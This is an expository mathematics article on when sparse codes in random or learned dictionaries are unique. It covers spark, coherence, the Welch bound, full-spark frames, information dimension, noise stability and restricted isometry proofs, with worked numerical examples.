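# Typical-case uniqueness of sparse codes in random and learned dictionaries

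## Dictionaries, sparse codes and the worst-case bound

Sparse coding represents a signal as a combination of a few vectors, called atoms, from a large collection called a dictionary. The signal is a vector y of m numbers, such as the pixels of an image patch. The dictionary is an m by n matrix D whose columns are the atoms, each of unit length. A code for y is a vector x of n coefficients with y = Dx. The code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and its support is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes how the problem grew out of image and sound processing. Harmonic sounds can be described with a few sinusoids, and images with sharp edges can be described with a few wavelets. A signal with both features calls for a dictionary that joins the two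 sets, which has twice as many atoms as dimensions.

When n exceeds m, a dictionary that spans the space has infinitely many codes for every signal, but a sufficiently sparse code is often the only one that sparse. Guarantees of uniqueness that cover every code and rely on the angles between pairs of atoms hold only up to about √m nonzero entries. Arguments that use randomness allow a number of nonzero entries nearly proportional to m.

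### One signal, two codes

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies how neural networks may store more features than they have dimensions. It gives an example in which colors are represented as points in a plane. Red is the atom (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the atoms point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A dark red with coefficients (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with coefficients (1, 2/3, 2/3) maps to the same point, because it is the dark red plus 2/3 of each atom, and the three atoms sum to zero.

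Sparsity selects the dark red here, because it has one active atom and the other code has three. If coefficients must be nonnegative, no two codes with at most two active atoms give the same point. If negative coefficients are allowed, two active atoms are already too many to guarantee uniqueness, because red minus green is the same point as minus two greens minus one blue. The general theory and the bounds below allow coefficients of either sign.

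Three separate questions arise here. One is whether the sparsest code is unique, which is a matter of the geometry of D alone.

Another question is whether a practical method finds that code. Trying every support is infeasible because a dictionary of 10,000 atoms has about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of 17. The general problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves every case. The usual substitute is ℓ1 minimization, also called basis pursuit, which picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values of the coefficients among all x with Dx = y. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, turn it into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. They write each coefficient as a difference of two nonnegative numbers, x_i = u_i − v_i, and minimize the sum of all u_i and v_i subject to D(u − v) = y. At the optimum, u_i and v_i are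 never both positive, since lowering both by the same amount would shrink the sum without changing the signal. In the color example, the sums are 1/3 for the dark red and 7/3 for the salmon.

The classical theorems on sparse codes assume that D is known, which becomes a serious issue for feature directions that researchers estimate from a trained network. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats dictionary learning, where the matrix is unknown, as conceptually harder than sparse coding with a known matrix. In *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) give conditions under which the data determine the dictionary, even with noise.

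### Spark

The exact condition for uniqueness uses what Donoho and Elad named the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its columns (atoms) that are linearly dependent. It differs from rank, the largest number of columns that are linearly independent. Elad (2019), in *Sparse and Redundant Representation Modeling of Signals*, shows the difference with a matrix whose first four columns are the coordinate vectors of four-dimensional space and whose fifth is the sum of the first two. Its rank is 4, but its spark is 3, because columns one, two and five are dependent.

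Every signal that has a k-sparse code in D has only one such code if and only if the spark of D exceeds 2k.

Suppose first that the spark exceeds 2k, and that two k-sparse codes x and x′ give the same signal. Their difference z = x − x′ satisfies Dz = 0 and has at most 2k nonzero entries. If z were nonzero, some set of at most 2k atoms would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption that the spark exceeds 2k. So z = 0 and x = x′.

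Now suppose the spark is 2k or less. Then some nonzero z with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies Dz = 0. Divide its support into two parts of at most k atoms each, let x hold the entries of z on one part, and let x′ hold the entries on the other part with their signs reversed. Then z = x − x′, so Dx = Dx′, and the signal Dx has two different k-sparse codes, x and x′.

Bruckstein and colleagues point out a useful practical consequence of the forward half. If the number of active atoms in a code is less than half the spark, that code is the sparsest possible, so the search can stop. In most combinatorial problems, examining a candidate solution does not show in this way that it is optimal.

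Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1 and no dictionary can make all k-sparse codes unique for k above m/2. Computing the spark of a given matrix is difficult because it generally requires a search through subsets of the columns. Coherence can be used instead and takes less computation.

### Coherence and the square-root barrier

The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Computing it takes one pass over all pairs. It bounds the spark from below:

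spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

To see why, take p dependent atoms, with coefficients c_i that combine them to zero, and let c_1 be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of the whole combination with atom 1 is also zero, so c_1 must cancel the contributions of the other p − 1 atoms. Each of these is at most μ|c_1| in size. Hence |c_1| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c_1|, which forces p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. This is Gershgorin's circle theorem, a standard bound on eigenvalues, in a simple case. Together with the spark theorem it gives the worst-case guarantee: every k-sparse code is unique if

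k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The same inequality ensures that ℓ1 minimization returns the code. Let e be any nonzero vector with De = 0, so that x + e is another code for the same signal. Applying the cancellation argument to each entry of e gives |e_i| ≤ μ/(1 + μ) times the total absolute sum of e. Any k entries therefore hold at most kμ/(1 + μ) of that total, which is less than half when k is below the bound. Adding e to x lowers the sum of absolute coefficients on the support of x by at most the absolute sum of e there, and raises it off the support by the absolute sum of the remaining entries of e, which is larger. Every other code for the signal therefore has a larger sum than x. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time, succeeds under the same condition.

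How small can μ be? The Welch bound gives a floor:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

Bandeira and colleagues prove the bound using the m eigenvalues of DDᵀ. These add up to n, the total squared length of the atoms, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least n²/m. The sum of those squares also equals the sum of all n² squared inner products between atoms. The n squared inner products of an atom with itself equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) are at most μ². So n + n(n − 1)μ² ≥ n²/m, which rearranges to the bound. Equality requires D to be an equiangular tight frame, meaning that all pairs of different atoms have the same absolute inner product and that the rows of D are orthogonal and of equal length.

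The Welch bound limits the sparsity that coherence can certify. Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017) note in *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* that for n ≥ 2m it implies 1/μ ≤ √(2m). The certified sparsity therefore stays below (1 + √(2m))/2 for any arrangement of the atoms, and doubling it takes about four times as many dimensions. This limit is called the square-root barrier or, in much of the literature, the square-root bottleneck.

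A sharper proof from the same information would not remove the barrier, because some dictionaries attain the spark bound. The three color atoms have μ = 1/2 and spark 3, the smallest values the Welch and spark bounds allow. They form a regular simplex, a set of s + 1 unit vectors spread as evenly as possible in s dimensions. Fickus and colleagues prove that an equiangular tight frame attains the spark bound if and only if it contains a regular simplex, and many known families do.

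*The Road to Deterministic Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property*, by Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues, gives a larger example. Its 6 by 16 dictionary has μ = 1/3, the lowest value possible at that size, but its first four atoms sum to zero. The sum of the first two therefore equals the negative sum of the other two, so codes with two active atoms are not always unique. The coherence bound guarantees uniqueness for one active atom, which is the true limit for this dictionary. The dictionary belongs to an infinite family, the Steiner equiangular tight frames, whose spark grows only like √m, so the barrier for these dictionaries reflects actual non-uniqueness of the codes.

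### The running example: 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 atoms

Take m = 1,000 and n = 10,000. The Welch bound gives

μ ≥ √(9,000/(1,000 × 9,999)) ≈ 0.0300,

so 1/μ is at most 33.3, and (1 + 33.3)/2 ≈ 17.2. Coherence can certify at most 17 active atoms.

The figure of 17 is an upper limit that real dictionaries may not reach. When n differs from 2m, a real dictionary can meet the Welch bound with equality only if 1/μ is an odd integer (leaving aside a few trivial sizes), and here 1/μ would be 33.3. Certifying 17 atoms would take a coherence below 1/33, within about one percent of the bound. Complex dictionaries can come close to the bound. The textbook by Bandeira and colleagues describes a construction that, for any prime m ≥ 5, yields m² + m atoms with coherence 1/√m. For m = 997 the coherence is 0.0317, so any dictionary made of 10,000 of those atoms has a certificate for 16.

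A dictionary drawn at random does much worse. Let the entries of D be independent Gaussian numbers, with each column then scaled to unit length. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, proved that the coherence of such a matrix approaches 2√(log n/m) as the matrix grows, where log is the natural logarithm. Here that gives 2√(9.21/1,000) ≈ 0.19. They also found the limiting distribution of mμ² − 4 log n + log log n, whose median is about −2.49. Solving for μ gives

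μ ≈ √((36.84 − 2.22 − 2.49)/1,000) ≈ 0.18,

and (1 + 1/0.18)/2 ≈ 3.3. The certificate covers 3 active atoms. A fourth would require a coherence below 1/7, or 0.143, and by the same limit law a Gaussian dictionary of this size essentially never has one.

| Dictionary with m = 1,000 and n = 10,000 | Coherence | Active atoms certified |
|---|---|---|
| Welch floor | 0.0300 | 17 |
| Gaussian | about 0.18 | 3 |

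The low figure for the Gaussian dictionary comes from its worst pair of atoms. A typical pair has an inner product of about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032, barely above the Welch floor. An inner product of 0.18 is 5.7 standard deviations out and has a chance of roughly one in eighty million for a single pair, but the dictionary contains fifty million pairs. The coherence bound assumes that every pair overlaps as much as the worst one and that all the overlaps add up with the same sign, when in a random dictionary most of them cancel. These assumptions are safe but far from what usually happens. For comparison, the limit from counting dimensions, k ≤ m/2, is 500.

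### What "typical" can refer to

Typical-case theorems replace a worst-case guarantee with one that holds with high probability over a random dictionary, support or set of coefficients. If the dictionary D is random, the guarantee may cover all k-sparse codes at once or only a single code chosen beforehand. If the support is random, D is fixed, the k active atoms are selected at random, and the theorem allows a small share of bad selections. If the coefficients are random, their signs or sizes vary while the active atoms stay fixed. Among the main theorems beyond the square-root barrier, those on Gaussian matrices, including those that use restricted isometry (a condition that keeps small groups of atoms nearly orthogonal), randomize the dictionary. Those for a fixed dictionary of low coherence usually randomize the support, and many also randomize the signs of the coefficients. Ivanitskiy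 and colleagues set every active coefficient to 1 and let each atom be active independently with the same probability. For nearly tight dictionaries of low coherence, their method then recovers the support with high probability at an expected sparsity of up to order m/log n, while their guarantees for every support stop at order √m. Such a result covers most supports in a given dictionary, whereas a theorem about random dictionaries covers most dictionaries but doesn't establish whether a particular one, such as a dictionary learned from data, is among them.

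## Why the sparsest code is almost always unique in a generic dictionary

A dictionary in m dimensions whose entries come from a continuous distribution has the largest possible spark, m + 1, with probability one. By the spark theorem, every code with at most m/2 active atoms is then unique. Almost all codes with fewer than m active atoms are also unique. For 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 atoms, these limits are 500 and 999 active atoms, whereas the coherence bound for a Gaussian dictionary guarantees uniqueness only up to 3.

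### Full spark

*Full Spark Frames* (Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon, 2011) calls a dictionary full spark if its spark is m + 1, which means that any m of its atoms are linearly independent. A random dictionary has this property if its entries are independent and each entry takes any given value with probability zero. The proof below follows an induction that *Distributed Compressive Sensing* (Baron, Duarte and colleagues, 2009) uses for Gaussian matrices.

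Any m atoms form an m by m matrix whose top-left entry is nonzero with probability one. Suppose the top-left block of size d − 1 has a nonzero determinant Δ. The block of size d then has determinant ωΔ + C, where ω is its bottom-right entry and C depends only on its other entries. This determinant is zero only if ω = −C/Δ. Since ω is independent of the other entries, which determine −C/Δ, the two are equal with probability zero. By induction, the whole matrix has a nonzero determinant with probability one, so the m atoms are linearly independent with probability one.

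The running example has about 10¹⁴¹⁰ sets of 1,000 atoms, but that number is finite, so the probability that any of them is dependent is still zero. Scaling the atoms to unit length does not change which sets are dependent. *Unique Reconstruction From Mean-Field Measurements* (2025) derives the zero probability from the continuity of the determinant, but a continuous function can vanish on a set of positive measure. The result follows instead from the fact that the determinant is a polynomial that is not identically zero, and such a polynomial vanishes only on a set of measure zero.

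### Codes with more than m/2 active atoms

When a code has more than m/2 nonzero entries, the same signal may have another code that is equally sparse or much sparser. Lai, Li and Mondo (2016), in *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization*, give an example with 64 dimensions and 128 atoms. Splitting a linearly dependent set of 65 atoms into groups of 50 and 15 gives a signal that can be written using either group alone.

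In a full-spark dictionary, for any support of k < m atoms, the coefficient vectors whose signal has another code with at most k active atoms form a set of measure zero. If the coefficients on that support are drawn from a probability density, their code is therefore the unique sparsest one with probability one.

To prove this, fix a support S of k atoms and let x be a code with that support. Suppose the same signal has another code, with a support T of at most k atoms. If T = S, the two codes are equal, because the atoms in S are independent. Otherwise S contains an atom s that is not in T, since T has no more atoms than S. If the span of S lay inside the span of T, then s would be a combination of the atoms in T, so s and T together would form a dependent set of at most k + 1 ≤ m atoms, which full spark rules out. The two spans therefore meet in a subspace of dimension at most k − 1. That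 subspace has no volume within the k-dimensional span of S, just as a line has no area within a plane.

There are finitely many supports T, so the union of these intersections also has measure zero. An invertible linear map takes the k coefficients on S to the signal, so the coefficients whose signal has another code at least as sparse also form a set of measure zero.

The argument fails at k = m because any m atoms span the whole space, so every signal has a code on every set of m atoms.

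The exceptional set grows with k. The spans of two disjoint supports of size k meet only at zero if k ≤ m/2, and in a subspace of dimension 2k − m for larger k. In the running example, the spans share a 200-dimensional subspace when each support has 600 atoms, and 998 of their 999 dimensions when each has 999.

### Three dimensions and five atoms

A case with m = 3, n = 5 and k = 2 is small enough to work out by hand. To keep the numbers whole, these atoms do not have unit length:

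a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (1, 1, 1), a₅ = (1, 2, 3).

Any three of the atoms are linearly independent, so the spark is 4. Uniqueness is guaranteed for every code only up to m/2 = 1.5 active atoms, so a code with two active atoms may not be unique.

The ten pairs of atoms span ten planes. The atoms a₁ and a₂ span the plane of points whose third coordinate is zero. A plane spanned by one of these atoms and another atom meets it only along the shared atom, where the signal needs just one atom. The three pairs that avoid both a₁ and a₂ each produce one line of exceptional signals, where t is any nonzero number:

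| Signal | Code on a₁ and a₂ | Rival code |
|---|---|---|
| (t, t, 0) | t a₁ + t a₂ | t a₄ − t a₃ |
| (t, 2t, 0) | t a₁ + 2t a₂ | t a₅ − 3t a₃ |
| (2t, t, 0) | 2t a₁ + t a₂ | 3t a₄ − t a₅ |

Every other signal in this plane, such as (3, 1, 0), has only one code with at most two active atoms. The ten planes contain 15 exceptional lines in total. A signal outside all ten planes has ten codes with three active atoms and none with fewer.

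As the first row of the table shows, equal coefficients on a₁ and a₂ always have a rival in this dictionary, even though they are a natural choice. The theorem for a fixed dictionary covers only "almost every" choice of coefficients, so it does not guarantee uniqueness when the coefficients follow a rule like this.

### From blind sampling to random dictionaries

An early form of the subspace argument comes from work on multiband signals, whose frequencies fill only a few bands. Bresler and Feng (1996), in *Spectrum-blind minimum-rate sampling and reconstruction of 2-D multiband signals*, showed how to sample such signals without knowing where the bands lie. Their sampling rate approaches the minimum set by the share of the spectrum the bands occupy. Feng (1998), in *Universal Minimum-Rate Sampling and Spectrum-Blind Reconstruction for Multiband Signals*, studied when the samples determine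 the bands.

The method divides the spectrum into n cells and keeps m of every n samples in a repeating pattern. This gives m equations in n unknowns at each frequency, and only the k unknowns for occupied cells are nonzero. A pattern is "universal" if any m columns of the resulting matrix are independent, which is the same property as full spark. Venkataramani and Bresler (1998), in *Further Results on Spectrum Blind Sampling of 2D Signals*, proved that with a universal pattern, k + 1 equations almost surely suffice if the unknown values come from a continuous distribution. They added that one can always construct "pathological examples" with several solutions.

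One test of the method used a radar map of the United States in which about 9% of the pixels were nonzero. Each small system had 8 equations and 20 unknowns, of which at most 7 were nonzero. The hardest systems therefore had k = m − 1, but the average number of nonzero unknowns was only about 1.8, so most systems were much easier. With noise at about 0.9% of the signal's amplitude, the search returned the wrong support in 0.16% of cases, and the error in the final image was about 8%.

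*Blind multiband signal reconstruction* proves that, if the bands are unknown, recovering every multiband signal requires a sampling rate at least twice the minimum for known bands. This corresponds to the requirement m ≥ 2k for sparse codes.

Elad's *Sparse representations are most likely to be the sparsest possible* (2007) extended the question to general dictionaries and replaced the worst-case limit of half the spark with a probabilistic limit at the spark itself. For a full-spark dictionary, "below the spark" includes k = m, where a typical code has no sparser alternative but does have equally sparse ones. Lai and colleagues therefore set the limit one atom lower, at k = m − 1. Elad also found that uniqueness holds with high confidence somewhat beyond the spark, which matters for dictionaries that are not generic.

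Baron and colleagues first fix a code with k active atoms, then draw a Gaussian dictionary independently of it. If m ≥ k + 1, it is the unique sparsest code with probability one.

The proof sets aside the last row of D and the last entry of y. For each possible support of k atoms, the remaining rows allow at most one code. To reproduce y, a wrong candidate x′ must also satisfy the last equation, so the last row must be orthogonal to the difference between x′ and the true code x. A Gaussian row independent of both codes is orthogonal to x′ − x with probability zero. Because there are finitely many candidates, the probability that any wrong one reproduces y is also zero. If m = k, removing a row leaves too few equations to determine the code on each support, and generically any k atoms can represent y.

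This version covers the equal coefficients that caused the problem in the small example. Only finitely many codes have active coefficients that all equal 1, so with probability one, a Gaussian dictionary makes all such codes with fewer than m active atoms unique at once. This doesn't extend to every real-valued code, because there are uncountably many and some can be chosen based on the dictionary.

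### The information-dimension limit

Wu and Verdú, in *Rényi information dimension*, treat this problem as data compression. The product Dx compresses the n random coefficients of x into m numbers, at a rate of m/n. They ask how low the rate can go while a decoder still recovers x with probability approaching one as n grows.

The answer depends on a quantity that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. Round a random number X down to a multiple of 1/N, and let H_N be the entropy of the result, which measures the average information needed to specify it. The information dimension is

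d(X) = lim H_N / log N, as N goes to infinity.

Suppose a coefficient is zero with probability 1 − γ and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution. Specifying whether it is zero takes a fixed amount of information, and specifying a nonzero value takes about log N more. So H_N is about γ log N plus a constant, and d(X) = γ. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) describes this value as the weight of the continuous component.

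*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) shows that the limiting rate for independent coefficients of this kind is γ. A linear compressor with a suitable decoder can make the probability of error tend to zero at any rate above γ, but the probability of error tends to one at lower rates. The lower limit requires a regularity condition, such as a linear compressor or a decoder that magnifies differences by at most a fixed factor. Without such a condition, a compressor could store many real numbers in one by interleaving their digits.

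The expected number of active atoms is γn, so the condition m/n > γ again requires this number to be below m. In the running example, m/n is 0.1. If γ = 0.09, the expected number of active atoms is 900, and the probability that the actual number exceeds 999 is roughly 3 in 10,000.

The limit relies heavily on exact arithmetic. Coefficients that can only be 0 or 1 have information dimension zero, so the theory gives no positive minimum rate. For 10,000 such coefficients, a single row of Gaussian numbers gives a different result for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible codes, but telling them all apart would take thousands of digits of precision.

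### Search and noise

Uniqueness does not provide a way to find the code, and the running example has about 10⁸⁶⁰ supports of 500 atoms, far too many to search one by one. Alexeev and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there is not even an efficient test for whether a given dictionary is full spark.

ℓ1 minimization does not reach these limits either. Lai and colleagues show that for k > m/2 there is some nonzero z with Dz = 0 that has at least half of its absolute sum on k atoms. Take any code on those atoms whose signs match those of z. Subtracting a small multiple of z gives another code for the same signal with an equal or smaller absolute sum, so ℓ1 minimization cannot single out the original. This affects every code with that pattern of signs, whatever the sizes of its coefficients, which is far more than a set of measure zero.

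The same paper tests an iterative alternative. The method runs ℓ1 minimization once, takes the k largest coefficients as an estimate of the support, and then minimizes the absolute sum of only the other coefficients. It repeats the last two steps until the result stops changing. In 1,000 trials at each sparsity with a 64 by 128 Gaussian dictionary, the method recovered codes with more than 32 active atoms. The paper does not prove that the method always converges to the right code.

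Noise is a more basic problem. In the small example, the signal (1, 1.001, 0) has a unique code with active atoms a₁ and a₂. The combination a₄ − a₃ gives (1, 1, 0), which is 0.001 away. An observer who measures the signal to two decimal places cannot tell which pair of atoms is active. Every signal outside the exceptional set is a positive distance from it, but that distance can be arbitrarily small.

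In the running example, a signal with 500 active atoms in a Gaussian dictionary has about 10⁸⁴⁹ other supports of 500 atoms that share no atom with its own. Each spans a random 500-dimensional subspace. The chance that a given subspace passes within a relative distance ε of the signal, measured as a fraction of the signal's length, is roughly (2ε)⁵⁰⁰ for small ε, so the expected number of subspaces this close reaches one at ε ≈ 0.01. Noise of about one percent is therefore enough to put the code in doubt, although every code of this sparsity is unique in exact arithmetic. With 999 active atoms, the corresponding distance is below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018) study the extreme case, in which a dictionary is so redundant that every signal has a k-atom approximation within a given error.

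Wu and Verdú show that stable decoding is possible at any rate above γ if the decoder may fail on a small share of codes. Their bound on how much the decoder magnifies noise does not depend on n, but it grows steeply as γ approaches the rate. At a rate of 0.1, and in their scaling, the bound is about 1,100 for γ = 0.05 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for γ = 0.09. They leave open whether a better decoder could avoid this steep growth. The decoder is also theoretical, with no efficient algorithm.

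Full spark does not guarantee stability, because it only requires determinants to be nonzero, however small they are. Alexeev and colleagues prove that full-spark tight frames exist arbitrarily close to any tight frame, including the 6 by 16 dictionary whose first four atoms sum to zero. In such a nearby frame, those four atoms are linearly independent, but their sum is still almost zero. Competing sparse codes that produced the same signal in the original dictionary therefore produce nearly the same signal in the new one.

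Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, warn that finding sparse codes is unstable in general, and prove stability only for sufficiently sparse codes in dictionaries with favorable structure. A guarantee that covers all k-sparse codes requires every set of 2k atoms to be far from linearly dependent, a property measured by restricted isometry constants.

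## Restricted isometry and its proof for random matrices

The restricted isometry constant δ_k of a dictionary D is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖x‖²

holds for every k-sparse vector x, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced it to measure how close the atoms come to being orthonormal when only a few are combined at a time. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions cannot preserve the length of every vector, because it maps some nonzero vectors to zero. It can still nearly preserve the length of every sparse one.

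The constant δ_k can also be defined using eigenvalues. The inner products among any k atoms form a k by k Gram matrix, and δ_k is the largest distance from 1 of any eigenvalue of any such matrix. For atoms of unit length, δ_1 is zero. Two such atoms with inner product c have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, so δ_2 equals the coherence μ.

### Uniqueness and noise

If δ_2k is below 1, every k-sparse code is unique. As in the proof of the spark theorem, the difference z of two k-sparse codes for the same signal is 2k-sparse and satisfies Dz = 0. The lower inequality gives (1 − δ_2k)‖z‖² ≤ 0, so z = 0.

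This proof does not use the upper inequality. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, point out that δ_2k < 1 is therefore not a necessary condition, although authors often call it one. Some group of atoms may stretch a vector so much that δ_2k exceeds 1 while all codes remain distinct. Uniqueness requires only that no group of 2k atoms has a Gram matrix with a zero eigenvalue, which is the spark condition.

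Restricted isometry adds a bound on the effect of noise. Let y = Dx plus noise of length at most ε, and suppose a search finds some k-sparse x′ whose signal also lies within ε of y. Then D(x − x′) has length at most 2ε, and

‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ_2k).

For δ_2k = 1/2 the error is at most 2.83ε. Full spark alone gives no such bound.

To guarantee unique k-sparse codes, the constant must refer to groups of 2k atoms, not k. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) gives an example with 2k atoms in 2k − 1 dimensions that, up to signs, form a regular simplex. Here δ_k = (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is less than 1/2, but two k-sparse codes with no atom in common produce the same signal. The case k = 2 occurs inside the 6 by 16 dictionary discussed earlier, which has δ_2 = 1/3 and four atoms that sum to zero.

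### Why ℓ1 minimization succeeds

Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals and Low-rank Matrices*, proved that ℓ1 minimization returns every k-sparse code exactly if

δ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

Earlier papers had raised the limit from 0.414 to 0.472, 0.497 and then 0.5. It cannot rise above 1/√2, because for any larger limit and any sufficiently large k, there is a matrix that satisfies the weaker condition and a k-sparse code that ℓ1 minimization fails to recover.

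A short version of the argument, with 1/2 in place of 1/√2, shows where the condition comes from. As in the proof for coherence, ℓ1 minimization can fail only if some nonzero h with Dh = 0 has at least half of its ℓ1 norm on k entries. Let a hold the k largest entries of h in absolute value, let b hold the rest, and let α be the average absolute value of the entries in a. No entry of b exceeds α in absolute value, and the ℓ1 norm of b is at most kα. Cai and Zhang's main lemma is that any vector with these two properties is a weighted average of k-sparse vectors u_i, each supported within the support of b and with no entry above α in absolute value. Each u_i has length at most α√k, which is at most the length of a.

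Since Dh = 0, Da equals −Db, so ‖Da‖² is minus the weighted average of the inner products of Da with the vectors Du_i. Candes and Tao bound these inner products using restricted isometry. For unit vectors v and w with disjoint supports, the inner product of Dv and Dw is a quarter of the difference between ‖D(v + w)‖² and ‖D(v − w)‖². Both are within 2δ_2k of 2, so the inner product is at most δ_2k in absolute value. Applying this bound to a and each u_i gives ‖Da‖² ≤ δ_2k‖a‖². But restricted isometry also gives ‖Da‖² ≥ (1 − δ_2k)‖a‖², so no such h exists if δ_2k is below 1/2. Cai and Zhang reach the threshold 1/√2 by applying the inequalities to mixtures such as a + (√2 − 1)u_i instead of to a and u_i separately.

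With noise of length at most ε, the method selects the code with the smallest absolute sum among those whose signals lie within ε of y. Cai and Zhang bound its error by

2ε√(2(1 + δ_2k))/(1 − √2 δ_2k).

At δ_2k = 1/2 this is 11.8ε, about four times the bound for an exhaustive search. If the true code has many small coefficients besides the k large ones, the bound gains a term proportional to the sum of the small coefficients' absolute values divided by √k.

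### The proof for random matrices

Candes and Tao used results on the singular values of Gaussian matrices to show that these matrices have small restricted isometry constants. Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008) gave an elementary proof in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*. Let the entries of D be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1/m, so that the atoms have length close to, but not exactly, 1.

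**Concentration for one vector.** Fix a unit vector x before drawing D. Each of the m entries of Dx is a weighted sum of Gaussians and hence a Gaussian with variance 1/m. So ‖Dx‖² is the average of m independent squared standard Gaussians, and its mean is 1. Boche and colleagues, in *A Survey of Compressed Sensing*, apply Markov's inequality to the exponential of the sum and optimize the exponent, which gives

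P(‖Dx‖² ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ exp(−(m/2)(ε − log(1 + ε))).

A similar bound holds for values below 1 − ε. Together, the two bounds imply that ‖Dx‖² differs from 1 by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−c(ε)m), where c(ε) = ε²/4 − ε³/6. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, this probability is at most 0.0004.

**A finite net.** A support of k atoms carries infinitely many unit vectors, so we approximate them with a finite set. We choose points one at a time on the unit sphere of that k-dimensional space, each more than δ/4 from all earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every unit vector on the support is then within δ/4 of a chosen point. Balls of radius δ/8 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + δ/8. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 8/δ)^k points, which is less than (12/δ)^k.

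**From the net to the sphere.** Apply the concentration bound with ε = δ/2 to every point of the net. Except with probability 2(12/δ)^k exp(−c(δ/2)m), every net point q satisfies 1 − δ/2 ≤ ‖Dq‖ ≤ 1 + δ/2. Let A be the smallest number for which ‖Dx‖ ≤ 1 + A for all unit vectors x on the support. Any such x has a net point q within δ/4, so

‖Dx‖ ≤ ‖Dq‖ + ‖D(x − q)‖ ≤ 1 + δ/2 + (1 + A)δ/4.

Because A is the smallest valid number, A ≤ δ/2 + (1 + A)δ/4, and solving for A gives A ≤ δ. The lower bound is then ‖Dx‖ ≥ 1 − δ/2 − (1 + δ)δ/4 ≥ 1 − δ. Squaring these bounds on length changes only the constants. Boche and colleagues work with squared lengths from the start and need a net with spacing 1/4 and at most 9^k points.

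**All supports at once.** There are at most (en/k)^k supports of k atoms. Adding up their failure probabilities gives a total of at most

2exp(k[log(en/k) + log(12/δ)] − c(δ/2)m).

For a fixed δ, this is tiny once m exceeds a constant times k log(n/k). So k can be as large as a constant times m/(1 + log(n/m)), and if n stays a fixed multiple of m, the permitted sparsity grows in proportion to m.

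The guarantee is uniform, meaning that a single draw of D covers every k-sparse code, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing D. The last three steps use only the concentration property of the Gaussian distribution. Entries of ±1/√m with random signs satisfy the same inequality with the same c(ε), and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to sub-Gaussian matrices, whose entries have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.

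The same inequality underlies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that N points in a high-dimensional space can be mapped into on the order of log N dimensions with little change in their pairwise distances. In *New and improved Johnson-Lindenstrauss embeddings via the Restricted Isometry Property*, Krahmer and Ward (2010) proved a converse. If D has small restricted isometry constants, randomly flipping the signs of its atoms produces such a map with nearly the optimal number of dimensions.

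### How a matrix with high coherence can pass

A Gaussian dictionary of the size used in the running example has a coherence of about 0.18. Gershgorin's theorem then guarantees only that the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of any s atoms lie within 0.18(s − 1) of 1. At s = 7 this distance exceeds 1, so the theorem no longer rules out a zero eigenvalue.

The worst pair has eigenvalues 0.82 and 1.18, which are close enough to 1 to be harmless by themselves. In a typical larger group, most of the overlaps cancel. Candes and Tao give the typical deviation of the eigenvalues from 1 as about 2√(s/m) + s/m, which is 0.21 for ten atoms, compared with the upper bound of 1.6 from Gershgorin's theorem.

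The worst group of s atoms is less regular than a typical one. There are roughly exp(s log(n/s)) such groups, and the probability of a small deviation of size t falls like exp(−m t²), up to a constant in the exponent. The largest deviation anywhere in the dictionary is therefore of order √(s log(n/s)/m). For pairs this is the coherence, up to a constant. For larger groups it grows like √s, whereas the Gershgorin estimate grows like s. The largest deviation stays below a fixed limit until s is of order m/log(n/m), while an estimate based on coherence fails at about √(m/log n). Baraniuk and colleagues attribute this difference to "subtle cancellations" that a test of diagonal dominance cannot detect.

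### No matrix needs fewer dimensions

The order k log(n/k) is the best possible for any matrix, random or not. Baraniuk and colleagues derive this from theorems of Kashin, Garnaev and Gluskin on Gelfand widths, which measure how small the intersection of a convex body with a subspace of given dimension can be. A counting argument gives the same order directly.

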